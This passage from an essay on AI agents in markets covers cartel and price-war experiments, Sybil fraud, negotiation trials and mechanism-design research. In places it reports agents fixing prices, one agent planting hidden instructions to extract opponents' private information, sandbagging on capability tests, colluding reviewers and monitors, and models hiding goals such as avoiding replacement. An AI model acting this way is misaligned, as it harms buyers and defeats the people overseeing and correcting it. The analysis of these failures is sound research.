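Each training market lasted only 32 days, though. With the published starting cash, overheads and tax, a firm that bought and sold nothing would finish with about 65 dollars. The untrained firms that went bankrupt must therefore have lost money through their own trading, by selling below cost or buying too much stock, and training could have raised survival a lot just by teaching the model not to do this. That would be useful, but it's easier than keeping a market healthy for a year. The opponents also never learned from the trained model's behaviour, so they couldn't discover, for instance, that it would let them undercut it.

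Customers pay for this stability, since a price of $2 is 50% more than five equal firms need to cover their overheads. Anthropic treated a price floor among sellers as collusion, while Karten and colleagues train agents to provide one. Both views can be right, because a floor at cost stops a ruinous price war, but a floor at twice the cost also transfers money from buyers to sellers.

### One seller with nine names

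A market can also fail because buyers don't know what they are buying. The economist George Akerlof described this problem as the "market for lemons". Suppose half of all used cars are good, worth 10,000 dollars to a buyer and 8,000 to their owner, and the rest are lemons, worth 2,000 to a buyer. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, 6,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain on sale, and buyers will pay only 2,000. Each unsold good car means a loss of 2,000 dollars, the difference between its value to a buyer and its value to its owner.

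Ratings are supposed to solve this problem, but they depend on sellers keeping their names. In a *Sybil attack*, one party operates many seemingly independent identities. Karten and colleagues built a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers, in which one dishonest agent controlled three, six or nine of the sellers. The agent offered only poor cars, described them as better than they were, and gave each identity its own writing style. A seller's reputation was the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When an identity's reputation fell below 0.3, the agent abandoned it and opened a new one with a starting reputation of 0.8.

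Suppose an identity begins with eight positive and two negative votes, and each cheated buyer replaces a positive vote with a negative one. The agent can cheat six buyers before its reputation falls below 0.3. If each buyer pays $20,000 for a car worth $5,000, the agent overcharges them by $90,000 in total, then gets a new identity with a reputation of 0.8 for free.

Buyers resisted fraud better than *Agent Bazaar*'s general conclusion, that models largely fail to regulate themselves, would suggest. When three of the twelve sellers were false, fraud accounted for less than 5% of revenue. When nine were false, they earned only 10% to 17% of it. Sonnet and GPT buyers were cheated more often than Gemini buyers. But buyers also made fewer purchases when more sellers were false. Bids fell from about ten per round to six, no doubt partly because only three honest sellers were left.

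The untrained buyers could have done better by using sellers' reputations consistently, since honest sellers had nearly perfect scores while those of false sellers fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. A prompt called the *Skeptical Guardian* included instructions to check the price against the claimed quality, consider the seller's reputation and look for patterns across offers. With six false sellers, it cut their share of revenue by about 30% and brought the buyers' average loss close to zero. Training the small Qwen model raised its detection rate from 88% to 92%, even as the number of false sellers grew from three to about seven. However, the trained buyer accepted only 17% to 33% of honest offers, so it was safer partly because it bought little.

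Better models may help. Anthropic had agents choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate, without warning the agents that any scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The agents could catch the liar only because the scouts' reports overlapped. A buyer who sees each car once has no overlapping reports to compare and must rely on reputation, so the reset to 0.8 remains a weakness in the market's rules however capable the buyers are.

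### Is the Economic Alignment Score a proxy?

Karten and colleagues combine their results in an *Economic Alignment Score*:

EAS = ¼ × [(1 − b)(1 − v) + d(1 − f) + m + p]

Here b is the share of firms that go bankrupt, v is how much prices fluctuate, d is the share of false sellers that buyers detect, f is the share of purchases that are fraudulent, m is the market survival rate and p is the agents' profit. All lie between 0 and 1. Training raised the Qwen model's score from 0.47 to 0.79, the highest of 20 models. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT 5.4 scored 0.38. Size didn't predict the score. Mistral 7B scored 0.57, while Hermes 4, with 405 billion parameters, scored 0.18.

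The score doesn't include what customers pay. Karten and colleagues call m the "welfare" term, but it measures whether the market survives, not how much buyers gain. Suppose five firms form a perfect cartel and charge $4 a unit. None goes bankrupt, the price stays constant and profits are as high as possible, so b and v are 0 and m and p are 1. In a second market, five firms charge a constant $1.40 and all survive, but each earns $0.40 a day instead of the cartel's $16, so p is 0.025. If the fraud term is 0.8 in both markets, the cartel scores 0.95 and the competitive market scores 0.71, although the cartel's 30 customers pay $78 a day more in total.

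The score is therefore a proxy, and an agent trained hard enough to raise it could learn to collude. The trained model's price of about $2 does not prove that it did, because the untrained Sonnet charged nearly the same. But the score would not show whether a model had colluded. Replacing the survival term with the buyers' gain would fix this particular fault, and Karten and colleagues already calculate that gain in the used-car market.

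The ranking also favours the trained model, because its training used the same two markets and rewarded much the same things that the ranking measures, such as detecting fraud and keeping the market healthy. Its lead over Sonnet shows that such training improves the behaviour it rewards. A fairer comparison would use a third kind of market that none of the models had trained on. The components of the score are also scaled to the best model in the comparison, so adding a model can change the scores of all the others.

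### Real goods and stronger agents

Project Deal, Anthropic's office market in real goods, also contained a hidden experiment. Claude agents traded for the 69 employees in four parallel markets, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two of the markets, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead.

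Opus got its owners better deals than Haiku did. For the same item, it earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in markets where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic cautions that the sales that took place weren't chosen at random, so the price effects may be overstated if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

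These price gains only move money between owners, but they give every owner a reason to upgrade. Suppose the stronger model costs an extra dollar per deal and wins $2.50 from an opponent with the weaker one. An owner who upgrades alone gains $1.50. If the other side has already upgraded, upgrading too costs a dollar but avoids a $2.50 loss. Both sides therefore upgrade, their advantages cancel out, and each is a dollar worse off than when both had the weaker model.

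Stronger agents would still be worth the expense if they found trades that weaker ones missed, but the figures show little sign of this. The market with real exchanges, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 of the 782 deals in the four markets, slightly less than a quarter. In the mixed markets, the additional deals that Opus users made may have been ones that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

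The people who got worse deals didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. Customers normally discipline a bad supplier by leaving, but these customers didn't know they had a reason to leave.

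Instructions mattered much less. Employees who told their agents to bargain hard sold their items for about 6 dollars more, but almost all of that was because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. After correcting for this, Anthropic found no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Hadfield and Koh's concern that owners will choose stubborn agents depends on owners being able to choose an agent's temperament. Telling Claude to bargain hard made little measurable difference, although a sample of 69 people could miss a moderate effect.

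### How well does an agent know its owner?

In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The agents had based their decisions on interviews of less than ten minutes. For Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. The participants also ranked ten books themselves, so Anthropic could check how well each agent understood its owner.

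An agent put 61% of the possible pairs among ten books in the same order as its owner, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but this accuracy still limits what trading can achieve. If all pairs matter equally, then of 100 swaps that look like improvements to the agents, about 61 are improvements and 39 are mistakes, a net gain of only 22. Anthropic concluded that the market's shortcomings came mostly from what the agents didn't know about their owners, and less from how they traded.

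The first welfare theorem assumes that people know what they want and buy accordingly. An agent that trades skillfully for a book its user doesn't want breaks this assumption, even if it's completely loyal. Another five minutes of conversation with the user would probably help it more than better bargaining would.

Anthropic also repeated each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were also told to make sure everyone got a book. On a scale from 0 to 1, ruthlessness raised owners' scores by 0.02 and using Opus instead of Haiku raised them by 0.12, according to two press reports, Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place, mais qui fixe les règles* and Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*. Clubic adds that the more considerate agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, so they did follow their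 instructions, but their owners' scores were only slightly lower.

The score uses Claude's ranking rather than the owner's, so it measures how well an agent pursued its own idea of what the owner wanted. The 0.12 is therefore good evidence that Opus bargains better, but weaker evidence that Opus's owners enjoyed their books more.

Agents from different makers may also use tactics that Claude's copies didn't try on each other. Michelle Vaccaro analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents in a competition at MIT. One of the most successful agents hid instructions in its messages that made its opponents reveal private information. Realtid reports that warm agents did consistently better than cold ones, which also suggests that ruthlessness doesn't reliably predict profit.

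### The same instruction, opposite failures

The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game formed a cartel, while many of those in *The Crash* went bankrupt, although both groups had much the same aim of making as much profit as possible. Profit depends on what rivals do, so telling agents to maximize it doesn't by itself determine the prices they set. Prices also depend on whether the agents expect to meet again, what they can see and say, and what happens to those who lose.

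Anthropic's sellers could talk to each other or watch a public list, so each knew the others would notice a price cut in the next round. In *The Crash*, firms could not talk, saw only a sample of the previous day's prices, and lost cash every day they failed to sell. By the formula for tacit collusion, five sellers can collude only if each has at least an 80% chance of another round, and a firm about to go bankrupt doesn't have that chance.

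The last surviving firm can also earn monopoly profits. If all 30 daily customers kept buying at Gemini's final price of $3.42, a monopolist would earn about $71 a day before tax, compared with less than $4 for each of five firms sharing the market at Sonnet's $1.94. A one-in-five chance of the monopoly would then be worth nearly four times as much as sharing the market, ignoring losses during the price war. Selling below cost may therefore sometimes be a gamble on outlasting the other firms rather than a mistake. That gamble can be profitable only because no new firms enter once the survivor raises its price.

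The outcome also depends on which model the firms use. Sonnet's firms all survived in a market where most of Gemini's went bankrupt. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently named their work "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents adopted the same strategy and all defected at once, even though they could communicate. Sellers that are copies of one model would therefore tend to all cut their prices too far or all hold back, whereas one seller in a varied group may make that mistake and fail alone.

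This happened most dramatically on a computer with limited capacity, much like the crowded server. Anthropic asked agents to get their jobs through a shared queue. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 per second. In one run, the computer received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) surveys trading rules from floor traders to AI agents and calls allocation the missing layer of the technical standards for agent commerce. The queue likewise had no rule for allocating its scarce places.

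### From five firms to real markets

These experiments are good evidence that certain failures can happen. Anthropic's sellers wrote down an agreement to fix prices, which shows that agents told only to maximise profit can do so. The experiments are much weaker evidence about how often such failures would happen in real markets, or how much harm they would cause.

*The Crash* ran each combination of conditions three times, with five firms per run. Each bankruptcy rate is therefore based on 15 firms, but these aren't 15 independent observations, because copies of a model that share a market tend to fail together. All the firms in a run also used the same model. Sellers in a real market will probably use several, and one cautious model among four aggressive ones might be the first to go bankrupt. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more in their behavior than its own did, since they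 will have different makers and histories.

Other features of the simulation probably exaggerate the danger. Its firms pay a daily tax of 5% on their cash, which no real firm does. The five products are identical, so no customer stays loyal to a firm for its quality or location. High prices also attract no new competitors. Karten and colleagues argue instead that the complexity of real markets is likely to amplify the failures. That may be true of fraud, since real products are harder to judge than a car with one of four quality grades. But it's doubtful for price wars, because differences between products usually soften competition.

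Project Deal avoids some of these problems because the goods were real. But the traders were volunteers from one company who had 100 dollars each at stake and knew that they would meet in the office the next day, so they had little reason to cheat. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation with agents for both buyers and sellers, suggests that such friendly conditions make the results look better than they would otherwise. The best models achieved good outcomes for the participants under ideal conditions, but did worse as the market grew, when manipulation and a bias towards fast responders appeared.

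Results about a particular model also go out of date within months. In the programming test, the older Opus 4.6 usually fought its rivals or never settled the dispute. The stronger Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce, although its agents were also quick to lock their rivals out. A marketplace that tests its sellers' agents would need to retest them whenever their owners switched models. It would also have to test them together, because an agent that prices sensibly on its own may still join a cartel or a price war.

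## Can payments and contracts repair the incentives?

The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game and the firms in *The Crash* could not change their payoffs. Agents that can make binding promises can agree to pay each other, which changes what each gains from an action.

### A fine for defecting

Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs in the middle column below. As in the earlier example, selfish agents both defect, and here they get 1 each. Now suppose they first sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 3.

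| Actions | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 5 | 3, 2 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If both defect, the payments cancel out. An agent that cooperates now gets 3 whatever its partner does, and one that defects gets 2 or 1, so cooperating is always better. Any fine above 2 would have the same effect. Both agents want to sign because they would otherwise get 1 each. Once they have signed, neither has a reason to incur the fine.

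*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) turned this idea into a general scheme for agents that learn by trial and error. The scheme adds a stage at the start of the game in which one agent proposes a contract. The contract sets payments between the agents for every situation and combination of actions, and it may include a fee for signing. The payments always sum to zero. If all the other agents accept, the payments apply for the rest of the game. If any agent refuses, they play the original game. An agent under contract can still take any action, but it can't avoid the payment the contract sets for that action.

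Arrangements without binding payments achieve less. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that letting agents give each other gifts during play doesn't change a game's Nash equilibria, since nothing obliges an agent to give. Contracts that commit an agent to an action without paying for it also fail when the action benefits only others, because no selfish agent would sign.

### Why selfish agents choose an efficient contract

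The main theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues is that if the agents can write any contract, with large enough payments, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the enlarged game gives the highest possible total reward. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a set of plans in which no agent would gain by changing its own plan at any point in the game, even one that play never reaches. This rules out empty threats, such as threatening to refuse work that would pay well.

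The prisoner's dilemma shows how the proof works. The second agent can get 1 by refusing to sign, so it won't accept less. Since the best possible total is 6, the first agent, as the proposer, can get at most 5. It gets 5 by proposing the fine of 3 and a signing fee of 2 that the second agent pays. Any contract with a smaller total would leave the proposer with less than 5, so it chooses an efficient one.

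With this fee, the second agent gets 1 whether it signs or refuses. If it refused, the first agent would have to lower the fee a little, but there would be no best fee, because one closer to 2 would always be better. Refusing therefore can't be part of an equilibrium.

The proposer takes the entire gain of 4. This doesn't matter to a designer who owns both agents, but it would matter to the second agent's owner in an open market. Limiting the size of the payments would make the split fairer but might lower the total. Letting several agents propose contracts can also lower the total, because an agent may use its own contract to improve what it would get by refusing someone else's.

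The theorem assumes that every agent sees the full state of the game and that the actions or their effects reveal who deviated. If the contract in the prisoner's dilemma could depend only on the pair's total payoff, Holmström's problem would return, because a total of 5 would show that an agent had defected but not which one. To deter the first agent, the contract would have to make it pay the second at least 2. To deter the second, it would have to require the opposite payment, and it can't require both.

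### Paying for a clean river

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts on five games with groups of two, four and eight agents. In Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples grow only while a river is clean enough. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. The contracts pay an agent up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste it removes, and the other agents share the cost. In Emergency Merge, slow cars hold up an ambulance that loses 100 points for every step of delay, while each car loses only 1. The cars won't give way unless they are paid, and the ambulance can cover their losses and still come out ahead.

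In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best possible total at every group size. In Cleanup and in Harvest, a game about overpicking apples, standard training sometimes failed, probably because agents chose contracts before they had learned how to play under them. The researchers' method, MOCA, imposes random contracts for the first nine tenths of training, so that agents learn to act under each one. It then freezes this behaviour and lets them learn which contracts to propose and accept.

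With MOCA, agents in the three complex games nearly always did at least as well as a central program that controlled all of them. The exception was Harvest with two agents, who had so much room that they hardly got in each other's way. The central program isn't perfect, because it has to search through every combination of the agents' actions.

The agents had less to work out than the theorem suggests. The researchers wrote the contracts by hand, having already worked out that cleaning needed paying for, and left the agents to choose a single number, such as the price of cleaning. The second stage of MOCA also required only two randomly chosen agents to accept a proposal, so in a group of eight, five agents had no say.

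### Paying for quality when the work is hidden

A principal that can't see an agent's actions can still pay for the result. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study an agent that secretly chooses both which language model to use and how many tokens to spend. The principal sees only the quality of the answer and pays the agent a share α of its value. More tokens improve the answer, but each one helps less than the last, and quality never exceeds a model's ceiling M. Below some share τ, a model isn't worth running at all. Above it, the agent produces a quality of M(1 − τ/α) and earns

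M × [α − τ − τ ln(α/τ)].

Suppose a cheap model has a ceiling of 60 and a τ of 2%, while a better model has a ceiling of 90 and a τ of 10%. The agent switches to the better model only when the agent's share reaches about 70%, which leaves the principal about 23. If the principal pays 14% instead, it gets the cheap model's work and keeps about 44. Paying for quality gives the agent a reason to work, but the principal deliberately settles for the worse model, even though the better one could have produced a combined surplus of about 60, compared with about 49 under this contract.

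Sreenivas and Larson fitted the formula to six pairs of real models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Simple learning algorithms played the principal and the agent, and they settled close to the predicted contract. Since these algorithms weren't language models, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a language-model agent would respond to a larger share.

### A principal that learns what to pay

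The principal may not know how much it must pay the agent. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) analyses a principal that learns what to pay while the agent learns how to act. The model has only one agent. At each step, the principal announces a payment for each possible action, and the agent then chooses an action.

Suppose a delivery agent gets 10 from a fast, dirty route and 5 from a clean detour. The principal loses 12 from pollution if the agent takes the fast route and 2 if it takes the detour. The smallest payment that makes the agent take the detour is 5.

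In the first phase, the principal finds this amount by *binary search*. If it knows the amount is between 0 and 12, it offers 6 for a batch of trips, and the agent mostly takes the detour. It then offers 3, and the agent mostly doesn't. Each batch halves the remaining range, so after ten batches the principal knows the amount to within about 0.01. It repeats the search for every action in every situation.

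In the second phase, the principal pays the estimated amounts and uses a standard learning algorithm to learn which actions are most profitable to buy. The most profitable choice for the principal is now also the best one for both sides together, because it has to compensate the agent for whatever the agent gives up. Here it saves 10 and pays 5, and total welfare rises from −2 to 3. If the detour saved the principal only 4, it wouldn't pay for it, and that would also be right because the agent would give up 5.

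Helou's theorem limits the *welfare regret*, the total welfare lost over T rounds compared with always acting in the best way. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order of

T^α + T^γ + T^κ.

The three terms are the losses from the search, the principal's learning in the second phase, and the agent's mistakes. All three exponents are below 1, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the largest exponent is 0.75, running the system 10,000 times longer cuts the average loss to a tenth.

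The third term of the bound looks too small. In the second phase, the principal pays barely more than the minimum, so the agent loses almost nothing by choosing a wrong action. An agent that learns well by its own standards can therefore make many more mistakes than Helou allows for. A corrected bound would probably still grow more slowly than T, so the main conclusion should hold. The definition of a rational agent also needs correcting. It compares the agent with a policy that is best without payments, so an agent that ignored every payment would qualify.

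The theorem also does not cover an agent that plans ahead. Suppose the search takes up the first 100 of 1,000 trips, and the agent turns down every offer below 8. It gives up at most 3 per trip, or 300 in total, during the search. The principal then pays 8 for each of the remaining 900 trips, which earns the agent an extra 2,700.

A simulation in the same paper supports a more modest claim. An agent chose between a fast action, a slower one and a detour that reduced pollution. When the principal subsidised the detour, welfare rose and pollution fell. But Helou set the subsidy by hand and kept it constant, so the simulation didn't test the two-phase mechanism.

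### Prices from a formula

If the designer has a formula for how well the whole system is doing, it can calculate the payments directly. Grassi (2026), in *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, has a planner pay each agent

tᵢ = −(system loss) + hᵢ,

where hᵢ doesn't depend on agent i's own action. VCG payments and difference rewards have the same form. The planner also gives each agent a price, which is the rate at which a small change in the agent's action would reduce the system loss. It computes all the prices at once by backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks. Each agent compares its price with its own costs, which the planner never needs to know.

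In a variation on Grassi's example, two agents make parts for a target of 10 units. The system loss is the square of the shortfall. The agents make x₁ and x₂ units at private costs of x₁² and 2x₂². The price per unit is twice the shortfall, so it starts at 20. Each agent raises its output until the price no longer exceeds its marginal cost. They stop at 4 and 2 units, where the shortfall is 4 and the price is 8. The system loss and the two private costs then add up to 40, the lowest possible total.

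Grassi proves that this works in general if actions are continuous quantities and the total loss is smooth and *strictly convex*, like a bowl with a single lowest point. Many tasks don't meet these conditions. The two warehouse robots that stayed with their parcels would still be stuck under Grassi's prices, because their problem has two good solutions with worse ones in between. A yes-or-no choice has no gradient, and nobody has a differentiable formula for the quality of a legal brief.

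The agents also have to adjust slowly. If output is 2 units short and both agents add 2, it ends up 2 over. When the system loss is a sum over all the agents, the adjustment each can safely make per round shrinks in proportion to their number, so ten times as many agents need about ten times as many rounds. Each round also takes about ten times as much computation, so the whole process takes about a hundred times as much.

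Budget balance isn't guaranteed, and Grassi doesn't examine whether agents would choose to take part or whether they could profit by manipulating the adjustment. In the example above, the first agent could profit this way by stopping at about 3.1 units and waiting for the second to raise its output from 2 to about 2.3. With hᵢ held constant, the first agent's payoff rises from −32 to about −30.8, while the total loss rises from 40 to about 41.4.

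### Abilities that agents can hide but not fake

Grassi's planner knows what the agents can do but not their costs. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), the designer knows neither what the agents want nor what they can do. The designer can test the agents, but an agent may fail a test on purpose, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*, though it cannot pass a test that is beyond its abilities.

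It helps the designer that agents can hide an ability from a test but can't fake one. Suppose some coding agents know only Python and others also know C. Agents that pass a C test get jobs worth 5 to them, and the rest get easier jobs worth 8, so an agent that knows C will fail the test on purpose. The designer can fix this by raising the value of the C jobs to 9. If agents simply stated their abilities, those that know only Python would now claim to know C, but they can't pass the test.

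Bergemann and colleagues prove a *revelation principle* for such cases. It states that a designer can use a simple mechanism to reach any result that a more complicated one could produce. In the simple mechanism, each agent reports what it wants and what it can do, then receives instructions on how to act. Each agent does best by reporting honestly and following the instructions. In the proof, the simple mechanism carries out the strategy each agent would have used in the complicated one. Designers can therefore limit their search to simple mechanisms.

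Designers still have to check for an agent that lies first and disobeys afterwards. A coding agent might deliberately fail the C test to get a job with little supervision, then use its knowledge of C to do something forbidden. The principle also guarantees only that honesty and obedience are one equilibrium. Others may be worse, and Bergemann and colleagues leave preventing collusion to future work.

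### Scoring agents on each other's reports

A designer that can't check an agent's report may be able to compare it with another agent's. An example from Bergemann and colleagues can be applied to two code reviewers. Half of all programs are safe. Both reviewers see a clean test if a program is safe, but one of them, chosen at random, sees a failure if it is faulty. The designer wants them to approve only safe programs, but the reviewers always prefer to approve.

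A reviewer's own test result affects what it expects the other reviewer to have seen. If it saw a clean test, it thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other did too. If it saw a failure, it is certain that the other saw a clean test. The designer works out the belief implied by each reviewer's report and rewards the reviewer according to how well that belief predicts the other's report.

| Own report | Score if the other reports "clean" | Score if the other reports "failure" |
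|---|---|---|
| "Clean" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Failure" | 1 | −1 |

If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer that saw a clean test expects 5/9 for telling the truth and 1/3 for lying. A reviewer that saw a failure gets 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for lying. A second part of the reward cancels the reviewers' preference for approving, and the mechanism forbids every action except the right one, so the designer always gets the decision it wants.

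The method works for any goal the designer has, provided that agents with different information or aims also have different beliefs about each other and the designer knows those beliefs. If the beliefs are close, the scores have to be multiplied by a large number. For example, when two possible beliefs differ by one percentage point and an agent gains 1 by lying, the multiplier may have to be 5,000. Multiplying rewards this much would be ruinous if they were paid in dollars, but Bergemann and colleagues point out that it adds no expense when they are points in training.

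Collusion is a serious threat to this scheme. Honest reviewers score 2/3 on average. If both always report "clean", they score 7/9 each, and the designer approves every faulty program. Each reviewer could score higher still by breaking the deal and reporting "failure", but a binding contract like the one in the prisoner's dilemma would prevent this, so the same kind of contract that lets selfish agents cooperate also lets them collude against the designer.

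Some evidence suggests that the basic idea works on language models. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) in which training with a related scoring method recovered most of the accuracy that models had lost when trained to deceive.

### Coupling two agents' rewards

The designer can also make each agent's reward depend on what the other does. Suppose two agents each report a quantity whose true value is 10. One prefers to report 1 too high and the other 1 too low, and each loses the square of the distance between its report and the number it prefers. Without any added reward, they report 11 and 9. If the designer's loss is the sum of the squared errors, it is 2.

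The designer doesn't know the true value or how biased the agents are, but it does know that their biases are equal and opposite. It adds the same reward to both payoffs:

−4.5 × (difference between the two reports)².

Each agent now balances its preference against the penalty for disagreeing. In the only equilibrium, they report 10.1 and 9.9, and the designer's loss falls from 2 to 0.02. Raising the factor from 4.5 to 49.5 cuts the loss to 0.0002. For biases that are opposed but unequal, Bergemann and colleagues derive a more complicated pair of rewards, which use the size of the disagreement to determine each agent's bias and cancel it.

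Collusion is less of a problem here, because the agents are biased in opposite directions. If these two made a deal to maximise their combined payoff, they would report about 10.05 and 9.95, which is even better for the designer. But the scheme depends on knowing how the biases are related, and copies of one model may well share a bias. If both agents were biased upwards by 1, they would both report 11, pay no penalty and leave the designer with its original loss of 2.

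### Why the impossibility theorems still hold

None of these results contradicts the impossibility theorems, because each scheme either drops one of the theorems' requirements or relies on an additional assumption.

| Scheme | How it avoids the theorems | What breaks it most easily |
|---|---|---|
| Formal contracts | Everyone knows the payoffs, and the contract can identify a defector | Actions that nobody can verify |
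| Learned payments | Repeated offers reveal the agent's costs | An agent that holds out for more |
| Prices from a formula | Payments don't have to balance | A loss with several low points, or a wrong formula |
| Scoring on reports | Rewards are free and unlimited, and the designer knows the agents' beliefs | Collusion |
| Coupled rewards | Rewards are free, and the designer knows how the biases are related | Biases that point the same way |

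If the agents in a formal contract had private information, they would face the problem of the buyer and the seller again. Suppose cleaning the river is worth 5 to the proposer, and the cleaner's cost is equally likely to be 1 or 4. The cleaner would always accept an offer of 4, which would earn the proposer 1. The cleaner would accept an offer of 1 only when its cost is 1, so that offer would earn the proposer 4 half the time, for an average of 2. The proposer therefore offers 1, and half of the worthwhile deals fail.

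The schemes of Bergemann and colleagues also require a designer that keeps its promises. A developer might promise not to restrict models that reveal a dangerous skill, then change its mind after seeing the results. Models that expect this have a reason to hide the skill, and researchers have seen models underperform after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

### Unresponsive agents and wrong objectives

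All the schemes assume that agents respond to rewards, which some language models don't. How much harm this does depends on the scheme. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates still gets 3 if its partner ignores the fine, because the partner has to pay it anyway. But with coupled rewards, if the second agent ignored its reward and kept reporting 9, the first would move from 11 to about 9.4 to avoid the penalty, and the designer's loss would be 1.4 instead of 0.02.

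The other weakness that contracts and prices share is that their objective can leave out people they affect. Christoffersen and colleagues call a contract efficient if it maximises the total reward of the agents who sign it, whatever its effect on everyone else. Suppose the two agents in the prisoner's dilemma are sellers, and cooperating means keeping prices high. The fine for defecting then enforces a cartel, and according to the theorem, selfish sellers will sign the contract. Grassi's prices likewise follow exactly whatever formula the planner supplies, even one that leaves out the customers.

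### The case for a separate research programme

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that mechanism design for teams of AI agents should become its own research field. In a typical team, a supervising model divides up a job and combines the results. Each worker model has read things that the supervisor hasn't, nobody can fully interpret its internal computations, and its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Recent experiments also suggest that models sometimes pursue goals that nobody gave them. Private information and conflicting goals also cause the problems that economists have studied between employers and employees.

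On this view, AI researchers have given new names to old problems in economics. A model that secretly works against its principal during a task is an example of moral hazard. One that behaves well until it has gained more trust is an example of *adverse selection*, in which an agent hides what kind of agent it is before the principal hires it. Economists have remedies for both, such as pay for results, random audits and contracts that lead different kinds of agents to choose differently. In one example, a mine owner who can't watch a worker expects a profit of $1,000 with a fixed wage and about $1,433 with a bonus for finding gold.

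Rauba and colleagues argue that better monitoring won't remove the secrecy, because a supervisor that had to read everything its workers read would gain little by delegating. This is a good argument for expecting some hidden information in any large team.

They are less convincing about whether models respond to incentives as the theory assumes. They reply that developers train models to optimise objectives, but a model trained to get high scores won't necessarily respond to a payment described in its instructions. Belotti and colleagues found no detectable effect from promises of money. If a model has a hidden goal of avoiding replacement, it is also unclear what bonus would change its behaviour.

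*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, supports work of this kind but lists several unsolved problems. One is that an agent may be able to do things its principal has never thought of. Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that a principal facing this problem gets the best guaranteed payoff by paying the agent a fixed share of output. Suppose an agent receives 20% and has a known way to produce 100 at a cost of 5, which earns it 15 after costs. It will prefer an unknown action only if that also earns it at least 15, so output must average at least 75, of which the principal keeps at least 60.

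As AISI points out, the result assumes that no action can severely harm the principal. Suppose an unknown action has a 90% chance of producing 200 and a 10% chance of losing 10,000. An agent that receives 20% of gains and bears no losses expects to earn 36 from this action, so it prefers the action to the safe one. The principal expects to lose 856.

AI agents may be better than people at making credible promises to each other, because they can share their code or reasoning. This would make formal contracts easier to enforce, but it would also make it easier for reviewers to collude, or for a monitor to side with the agent it is watching. Unlike an employer, a developer can respond to what an agent does by training it to want different things. An agent that understands this may behave well only to avoid being changed.

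These doubts suggest what to test first, though none is a reason to abandon the programme. Christoffersen and colleagues tested their contracts on learning algorithms that weren't language models, as did Sreenivas and Larson. Grassi ran numerical experiments, and Helou simulated only a fixed subsidy. Malenfant's game of hidden dangers would be a good test of a contract on language models. When a query costs 0.25, two agents that help each other get 0.40 each, but either could get 0.50 by abandoning the other. A fine of slightly more than 0.10, paid to the partner, should remove the incentive to do so. Running the game with and without the fine would show which models respond to a contract.

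## What can be done when no single body sets the rewards?

A fine for abandoning a partner works only if someone can identify the agent that did it and collect the money. A designer who owns all the agents can easily do both, but in an open market the agent may leave and return under another name.

The earlier repairs relied heavily on a single designer, as the crowded server shows. There, a difference reward of 11 − 2x kept the sixth agent away. If nine people own the agents, the server's operator can announce this reward, but each owner decides what their own agent pursues, and an owner who wants throughput will ignore it. If the operator admits one agent per owner, an owner can get five in by signing up under five names. The formula also treats every job as equally valuable, although one owner may be processing hospital records and another sending spam.

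The operator can still charge each user for entry. If the fee equals the value of 4.5 jobs per minute, a fifth agent joins because it would get 5 jobs per minute, but a sixth stays away because it would get only 4. The fee works regardless of what the agents want or what names they use, but it covers only this server. Nobody owns the whole economy, so nobody can charge for every harm in it or calculate the G needed to set those charges.

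### Sandbox economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, discusses what people could build instead. It uses the term *sandbox economy* for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. It classifies these economies by whether somebody designed them or they emerged by themselves, and by their *permeability*, meaning how far events inside them can affect the human economy and vice versa.

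| | Low permeability | High permeability |
|---|---|---|
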